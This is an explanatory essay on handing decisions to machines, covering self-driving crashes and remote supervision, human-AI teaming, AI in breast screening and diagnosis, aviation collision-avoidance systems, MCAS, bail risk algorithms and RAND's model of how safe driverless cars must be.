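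The volunteers caught nearly all the malfunctions the automation missed when monitoring the engine was their only task. So complacency isn't inevitable, and it may be partly a sensible decision to direct attention where it seems needed. But the sessions were much shorter than a working shift, and someone supervising a car can easily find something else to do, such as look at a phone.

### Supervised cars

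An Uber test car was under human supervision when it killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact as she walked a bicycle across the road. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict her path properly. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it detected that a crash was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to avoid reacting to false alarms.

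Uber relied on the operator behind the wheel to handle such emergencies. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before impact, too late to prevent it. The NTSB called prolonged distraction like hers a typical effect of automation complacency. It gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. The company had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the footage from the cameras pointed at them.

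Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that this system would have prevented 17, so it would probably have been a better backup than the human was.

In its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, NHTSA found that people driving their own cars had failed in ways similar to the employee in the Tempe crash. When the agency closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. It set aside about half for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver's fault, which left 467.

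| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, and an attentive driver would have had time to respond | 211 |
| The Tesla left a slippery road | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver accidentally switched off automatic steering | 111 |

NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough detail to tell, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not keep drivers attentive enough and that its controls were too permissive.

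These counts show how supervision fails but not how often. NHTSA did not know how far people had driven with Autopilot on, so it could not calculate a crash rate. It also could not count the crashes that drivers prevented by taking over. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings and controls. The following April, NHTSA opened a recall query because cars that had already received the update were still crashing. It later took a similar step over Waymo's school-bus fix.

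Better evidence on the overall effect comes from insurance claims and police records. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compared BMW, Mini and Nissan cars with different combinations of features. In 2024, they reported no convincing evidence that adding Level 2 automation to the cars' other safety features prevented any more crashes. Harkey, the IIHS president, described it as a convenience, like heated seats, rather than a safety feature. The studies covered older models, and the researchers could not always tell whether drivers were using the system when they crashed, so the results don't rule out a modest benefit from newer systems.

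One possible explanation is that drivers pay less attention once they have seen the machine work, as Bainbridge argued. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, filmed 20 volunteers in cars with driver assistance. Those with a Level 2 Volvo were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month of use as at the start. The study was very small, but its result fits Bainbridge's argument.

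With automatic emergency braking, which prevents many rear-end crashes, the person drives and the system intervenes if they fail to brake. Level 2 automation reverses these roles and has the person watch the machine, although a machine can keep watch for hours without losing concentration.

### When the supervisor is wrong

An attentive supervisor can still overrule a machine that was doing the right thing. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an example from Austin on the morning of January 12. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. The car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

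The car's software correctly stopped and sent the right question to a remote worker, whose answer led the car to commit a violation. The other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars, so human drivers at the scene did no better. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is unclear whether the worker was careless, had a poor view or misunderstood the question. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces new standards for remote operations staff, which may help if training was the problem.

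Whether a supervisor reduces errors depends on how many he corrects and how many he introduces. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that he wrongly overrules. The combined error rate is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

This is lower than *e* only if

$$f < \frac{e}{1-e} \times c$$

Suppose the machine makes one error in 1,000 decisions and the supervisor corrects 80% of them. He reduces the total number of errors only if he wrongly overrules fewer than one correct decision in 1,250. If the machine improves to one error in 10,000, the limit becomes one in 12,500. So as the machine improves, its supervisor has to wrongly overrule it less often, even though he gets less practice at recognising real errors.

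The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but stopping a car unnecessarily usually does less harm than letting it hit someone. Many more false alarms are therefore acceptable from a supervisor who can only stop the car. The remote worker in Austin could make a stopped car go, which is a more dangerous power.

A team of remote workers large enough for an ordinary day may also be too small when the whole fleet needs help with the same problem. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said its software can treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm, and that so many requests came in at once that the answers were late.

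### Do people and machines do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. The tasks included classifying images, detecting fake reviews and writing text. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output.

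On average, people and machines working together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. This average shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), and the results varied widely between experiments.

The result depended mainly on whether the person or the machine performed better alone. When people were better, adding the machine's advice improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the machine was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example of each, with performance measured as the share of correct answers.

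| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. The volunteers who classified birds could recognise many of the machine's mistakes and accept its help otherwise. Those who looked for fake reviews did only slightly better than guessing, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule a machine that was usually right. Showing people the machine's level of confidence or an explanation of its answer, both common aids, made no significant difference.

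Combining people and machines reduced performance on average when people had to choose between given options. Combinations did better when people had to create something, such as a piece of text, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the average gain there could have been due to chance.

These findings should be applied to safety with care, because most of the experiments involved ordinary decisions with little at stake, and the participants were often not experts. Participants were also given a case to judge, whereas someone supervising a car must first notice that there is something to judge, which is probably harder. But a trained supervisor may know things that the machine doesn't, such as that a road crew has moved its cones. The experiments also predate current AI systems. If machines have since overtaken people at more tasks, the pattern implies that human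 review will reduce accuracy more often, unless people get better at knowing when to defer.

The case for adding a person who can overrule the machine is strongest where that person is good at spotting the errors the machine makes. A lower error rate for the machine isn't by itself a reason to add one. A company could test a supervisor by inserting known errors into his work and recording how many he catches and how many correct decisions he wrongly overrules.

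### Who takes the blame?

If the person nominally in charge of a machine can't realistically catch its errors, keeping them in charge changes who gets the blame without making anyone safer. The arrangement can still look like a safe compromise between delegation and human control, because the machine does the work and a person remains responsible for it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system and its maker by taking the blame for a failure over which he had little control. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes although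 the control room had given them misleading information.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash largely fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since her job was to watch the road and she chose to look at her phone. But Uber had designed the delay before braking, switched off the factory system and left one person alone to do a task people predictably fail at.

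Even if Elish is right, it can be fair to hold supervisors responsible for ignoring an error when they had time to notice it, enough information to recognise it and a working way to stop it. A Tesla driver who has a stationary truck in view for ten seconds has more chance to prevent a crash than one whose car swerves half a second before impact. But the first driver's inattention is also foreseeable, so holding him responsible doesn't excuse a company that could have designed the system to keep him attentive or to stop without him.

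Austin's rules for school buses avoid part of this problem. The city sends the citation to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a driverless taxi is Waymo. After the January 12 incident, the company couldn't pass the ticket to the remote worker who had answered "No". The rules penalise the organisation that trains him, writes the question he sees and can change what the car does with his reply, though they don't make his answers more accurate.

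## Do machines outperform people in medicine, aviation and the courts?

Some of the best evidence comparing machines with people comes from hospitals, where researchers can assign patients at random. Comparisons between Waymo and human drivers need many corrections because nobody assigns car journeys that way. Aviation and the courts have longer histories of using machines or formulas in decisions, with very different results. In each field it matters what researchers measured, which people they compared the machine with, whether the machine acted alone, and whether anyone then delegated the decision to it.

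### Breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could replace some of that reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

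| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that cancer detection was 29% higher in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. That is a good result, but finding more cancers isn't always better for patients. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women who learn of them may have unnecessary surgery.

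A better test is the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. If the software helps to find dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 12% fewer in the AI group, but the true difference could range from 35% fewer to 18% more. They had decided in advance to call the AI method "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20%, so it passed narrowly. The trial shows that AI support is unlikely to increase interval cancers much, but not whether it reduces them.

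The researchers also reported higher sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other:

$$\text{AI: } \frac{338}{338+82} \approx 80.5\% \qquad\qquad \text{standard: } \frac{262}{262+93} \approx 73.8\%$$

Most of this gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. So if many of the extra cancers were harmless, the higher sensitivity is less of a benefit than it appears. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging, but the trial's analyses did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

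MASAI compared a radiologist plus software with two radiologists. The software's only independent decision was whether a second radiologist would look. A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), went further by having software clear low-risk examinations with no human reading, while two radiologists read the rest with its help. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so none of them depended on the software. The software-led method cut radiologists' workload by 64% and found 15% more cancers, but it also recalled 15% more women, a larger increase than the researchers had been willing to accept.

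According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the two methods together found 252 cancers. The software-led method alone found 54 of them, and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, the software had cleared 11 as low risk, so in ordinary use no radiologist would have read those mammograms. A health service that let the software decide which mammograms radiologists read would find more cancers, but would have to explain the 11 misses to women whose mammograms no one had read.

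Performance also varies between places, as it can when a self-driving car leaves its operating domain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of software working alone and estimated a 0.89 chance that it would rank a random cancer above a random healthy image, but in a new screening programme that figure could plausibly range from 0.73 to 0.96. The reviewers concluded that the evidence supports using software as a second reader but not as a replacement for radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that Google's system caught more cancers than the first human reader in old British mammograms. When researchers installed it at 12 sites, however, the new images differed enough that they had to reset its threshold for flagging a scan.

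Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they are short of radiologists, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

One narrower task has been fully delegated to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a system that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist's review. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The system had to meet targets that the American regulator had accepted beforehand, rather than outperform doctors. Patients with a positive result go to a specialist.

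Hospitals have also adopted software on much weaker evidence. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals installed before anyone had tested it independently. Independent researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false.

### Diagnosis by language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can suggest diagnoses from a written description of a patient, and they do very well on test cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave 143 difficult published cases to o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of the cases. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, it scored 89%, against 34% for doctors using conventional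 references and 41% for doctors using GPT-4, an older model.

Some results were less clear. On six other diagnostic cases, the model scored about 20 percentage points higher than doctors, but chance could explain the gap. It was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, claimed "superhuman" results throughout. The published title drops the word, which seems right.

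Written cases are also easier than patients, because a doctor has already decided which facts belong in them. So the same team tested o1, a later version of the model, on the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two experienced doctors diagnosed the patients from the same records, and two others rated all the answers without knowing which came from the model. The table gives the share of patients for whom the model and each of the first two doctors named the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

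| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage the model was right about nine more patients than the better of the two doctors. By admission, when the records held much more information, its lead was two patients. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The records were real, but the patients had already gone home or to a ward, and the doctors it was compared with never met them, so they couldn't see whether someone was grey and sweating. The study also didn't test deciding who needs help first and where to send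 them, which takes up much of emergency doctors' effort.

Doctors who can consult a model don't necessarily do as well as the model alone. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in many other tasks where the machine outperformed the human. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' decisions.

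The best evidence from real treatment comes from a Kenyan trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. The officers saw 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with AI, but the true figure could be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher.

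The model did improve the officers' written diagnoses and treatment plans. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers fully followed only a fifth of these warnings, and the experts thought the officers' response was justified in just 28% of cases. Patients might have done better if the officers had used the advice better, but most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so no adviser could have reduced failures by much. No one in the trial let the model treat a patient, so the results can't show what would have happened if they had.

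### What happens to doctors' skills?

Doctors who work with a machine may get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that highlights possible growths on the screen helps doctors find them. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40% to 55%.

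Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before AI software was introduced with the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). According to Sánchez, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

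But something other than lost skill might have caused the change. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so those examined without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors did 1,382 colonoscopies in that period, 734 of them with AI, so they may also have been busier, and the hospital shift trials showed how easily the effects of workload can be mistaken for something else. Three months is also too short to tell whether the change would last.

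If the drop is real, its importance depends on how often the software is unavailable. A clinic that always has it may still find more adenomas than it did before adopting it. But if the loss of skill lasts, doctors who take over when the software fails would be worse than doctors were before it existed.

### Collision avoidance in the air

Airlines have gone further than hospitals and instruct pilots to follow a machine's instructions over a person's. Nearly all airliners carry TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be at their closest. If there is a risk of collision, usually less than a minute away, it instructs the crew to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Pilots normally still fly the manoeuvre themselves,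 but the system selects it.

In 2002 it wasn't clear enough whether a crew should follow TCAS or an air traffic controller when their instructions conflicted. On the night of July 1, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before impact and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

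The German investigators named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS as the immediate causes. They also criticised the rules on using TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, now tells pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller instructs otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

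This rule removes the danger of two crews taking orders from different sources, which is what happened at Überlingen. Descending would have been a reasonable instruction for the Tupolev if the Boeing had stayed level. The rule doesn't depend on TCAS having better judgment than controllers, and no one had run a trial comparing them to justify it. TCAS has no information about the weather or the controller's plans, but it has a current measurement of the other aircraft. It also has the instruction given to the other crew, which the controller in Zurich didn't know. TCAS had a weakness too. Its software could reverse an instruction when one crew failed to comply, but it didn't do so at Überlingen. Engineers improved this in a later version.

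The US Air Force has delegated the manoeuvre as well. Since 2014 it has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot hasn't pulled up by the last moment when a crash can be avoided, the system rolls the aircraft upright, climbs and then returns control. In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn and his F-16 dived towards the ground faster than the speed of sound. The system recovered it while his instructor was shouting at him to pull up.

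By 2019, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least seven pilots. In each case the pilot had already failed to act and flight data show where the aircraft was heading, so these cases don't need the human benchmark that crash rates do. The designers ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing crashes. The system waits longer to act than an alert pilot would, so it seldom overrules one who is flying correctly, and the pilot can override it.

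The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system without such limits. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply and might stall. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors, and it could activate repeatedly. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor indicated a steep climb that wasn't happening. The captain countered the system more than 20 times before the crew lost control and the plane crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

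Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the motor that MCAS used. But it hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the NTSB later found that Boeing hadn't adequately considered the many other alarms that the same faulty sensor would set off. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had met the fault, switched off the motor and landed safely, so recovery was possible, but it was not something to depend on. After the first crash, analysts at the American aviation regulator estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime if MCAS wasn't corrected. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts once per event and can't push the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up.

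### Predicting what defendants will do

Courts need predictions about people, and psychologists have compared experts with formulas at making such predictions since the 1950s. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies in which both predicted the same thing, such as a diagnosis, success at college or a return to crime. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33–47% of studies and the expert in 6–16%, and the two were about equally accurate in the rest. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person, even though the interview gave them information that the formula often lacked.

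At a bail hearing soon after an arrest, a judge must decide whether to release the defendant until trial. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm on some of these cases, using the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age but not race, and tested it on others. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm ranked riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

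The researchers estimated that the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. For every 1,000 defendants, that means about 84 would miss court instead of 112, or about 153 would be jailed instead of 264.

However, nobody knows whether the people judges jailed would have returned to court. If the algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, that decision can't be scored. The judge may also have had a good reason that isn't in the data, such as how the defendant behaved in the courtroom.

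The researchers avoided part of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received similar cases because courts assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The algorithm then picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, to jail. That leaves 80 released in each group, and the group with fewer missed court dates was better selected. The algorithm beat the stricter judges in this test, but the test can only show that the algorithm is better at choosing whom else to jail. The headline estimates also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so they depend on the assumption that those people would behave like released defendants with the same predicted risk.

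These gains exist only in simulation, and courts that adopted risk scores have had less success. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk score. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that releases increased slightly but the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits, and that missed court dates and crime before trial rose.

Judges who override an algorithm usually make less accurate decisions than it would. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. In a well-known example of a justified override from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a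 man will go to the cinema on Friday as usual, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. A few judges apparently recognise such exceptions, while most mistake ordinary cases for them.

Algorithms don't always outperform judges, though. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in one Wisconsin county that randomly determined whether the judge saw a risk score. Seeing the score didn't make bail decisions more accurate, and following it automatically would have made them less accurate. The score was a simple points system, much cruder than the New York algorithm, so both results can be right. A court would need to test the particular score it planned to use.

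People also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white ones. The company replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, as an invented example shows:

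| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will be rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Will be rearrested and rated high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Won't be rearrested but rated high risk | 200 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that prove right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of harmless people rated high risk | 40% | 17% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the score catches 60% of future rearrests in each. Yet among people who are not rearrested, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating, purely because that group has a higher rearrest rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no imperfect score can equalise all of these measures when the groups' rearrest rates differ. Better data won't settle which measure matters most. The rates are also disputable, since arrests depend partly on where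 police patrol.

A judge's errors can be unfair in the same ways, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could have reduced racial disparities in jailing while keeping its other gains. But a defendant can ask a judge for reasons. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced with the help of a COMPAS score, argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company behind it kept the formula secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score but not to make it the deciding factor, so they must have other reasons for the sentence. Publishing the formula would meet part of Loomis's complaint, but it wouldn't tell him why his own case should follow the pattern of other people's.

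### Which decisions did people hand over?

The size of the machine's advantage doesn't explain where people have delegated decisions. Judges in New York kept the decision even though the algorithm was expected to bring large gains, while the retinal system only had to meet fixed targets and now diagnoses patients alone. Other differences between the tasks seem to matter more.

| System | Task | When an error becomes visible | Agreement on what an error is | If the machine isn't used | What people delegated |
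|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Climb or descend | Within a minute | Near-complete | Crew and controller keep aircraft apart | The decision |
| Ground-collision avoidance | Pull up | Within seconds | Near-complete | Pilot flies as before | The decision and the manoeuvre |
| Retinal screening | Refer or clear | When a specialist examines the eye | High | Specialist examines the patient | The diagnosis |
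| Mammography in MASAI | Find cancers | Up to two years later | Partial, because some cancers are harmless | Two radiologists read the images | Whether a second radiologist looks |
| Bail scores | Predict missed hearings or crime | Months later, or never if the person is in jail | Low | Judge decides | Nothing |

The three systems to which people delegated most each have a narrow task, fairly quick feedback, an agreed measure of error and a safe fallback. The feedback and the agreed measure let engineers find faults and prove that they have fixed them. A safe fallback limits the harm from faults that no one has found yet. These are only a handful of cases, though, and other pressures also encouraged delegation. Screening programmes are short of radiologists, and a pilot with 20 seconds to avoid a collision has no time to question the machine's advice.

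People can also delegate a task when one of these features is missing. MCAS had a narrow task, and anyone would agree that pushing a climbing airliner towards the ground was an error. But it had no safe way to fail, because the aircraft's only protection from a bad sensor was a crew who had never heard of the system.

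## How much safer than people must a driverless car be before it replaces them?

Regulators could allow driverless cars as soon as they crash slightly less than people do, or hold them back until they hardly crash at all. Waiting spares people some of the cars' early mistakes, but human drivers keep crashing in the meantime. More than 36,000 people die on United States roads each year, so a long wait could lead to many additional deaths.

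### The case for not waiting

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a simple model for comparing the two policies. The user chooses how fast travel grows, how quickly ordinary cars get safer, when driverless cars arrive and how fast they spread. The user also chooses how safe driverless cars are at first and later, whether they make people travel more, and whether cars already sold can receive improvements. From these inputs, none of which it predicts, the model estimates road deaths each year with and without driverless cars.

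RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the futures they ran.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | By 2035 | At launch |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

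An early launch saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures that Kalra and Groves modeled, and in the near term in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that they also compared a 10% standard with a 75% one, and the 10% standard still saved more lives in the long term.

A 10% advantage saves few people at first. Suppose 40,000 people would die on the roads each year, and driverless cars cover 5% of miles and are 10% safer. They save about 0.05 × 0.10 × 40,000 = 200 lives a year. Once they cover 80% of miles and are 90% safer, they save 28,800. Launching early saves more lives mainly because people replace their cars slowly, so a 20-year head start puts far more driverless cars on the road by the time they are much safer than people. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016)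 suggested that releasing even cars slightly worse than human drivers might save lives in the end, if developers used the experience to improve them quickly. That would mean accepting certain early deaths for later savings that depended on improvements nobody had yet made.

The most important assumption is that cars need wide use to become much safer. Waymo's history is evidence against this. After years of supervised testing and only 3.8 million driverless miles, the company had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers. A regulator who required a 75% improvement would probably have delayed Waymo by far less than 20 years. A weaker company might depend more on wide use to improve, but it would expose the public to a worse car in the meantime.

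Kalra herself didn't recommend launching at 10%. She warned that a backlash against one crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and thought the right moment was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The closest thing to a test so far is the Cruise crash of 2023, which ended that company's driverless service but not Waymo's. The model also leaves out hacking, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, and a successful attack on a large fleet could be worse than any ordinary fault. (Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and says it had no influence on the work.)

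### Fewer crashes per mile, but more miles

The number of people hurt depends on how much the cars drive as well as how well they drive:

$$\text{total crashes} = \text{crashes per mile} \times \text{miles}$$

If every car were 10% safer per mile, an 11% increase in travel would cancel the benefit (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). *When human beings are like drunk robots* (Sparrow and Howard, 2017) cites an estimate that driverless cars could add up to 14% to the miles Americans travel just by serving older people, people without licences and people with medical conditions that restrict driving. Sparrow and Howard also expect longer commutes and more deliveries. With 14% more travel, a fleet 10% safer per mile would have about 3% more crashes.

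An 82% reduction, like Waymo's for injury crashes, is much harder to cancel:

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.82} \approx 5.6$$

If Waymo's cars replaced human drivers, total travel would have to grow to about 5.6 times its current level before there were as many injury crashes as now. Waymo gives a far lower figure on its safety page, saying that its cars would cause a net increase in crashes only if they raised overall travel by "over 80%". Suppose people in a city drive 100 million miles a year. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, they have 377 injury crashes. At Waymo's own rate of 0.67, its cars would have 67 over the same distance, and could drive 563 million miles, or 463% more, before reaching 377. Waymo's 80% would be right only if people drove the extra miles, at the human crash rate, so the company has understated its advantage here.

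But Waymo's figure can also be too high. If its cars replace only a tenth of the city's driving, the remaining human drivers have 339 injury crashes and Waymo has 7, for a total of 31 fewer than before. Another 46 million Waymo miles would cancel that gain, even though overall travel would have risen by only 46%. The earlier limit of 5.6 Waymo miles for each human-driven mile replaced is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the size of the fleet.

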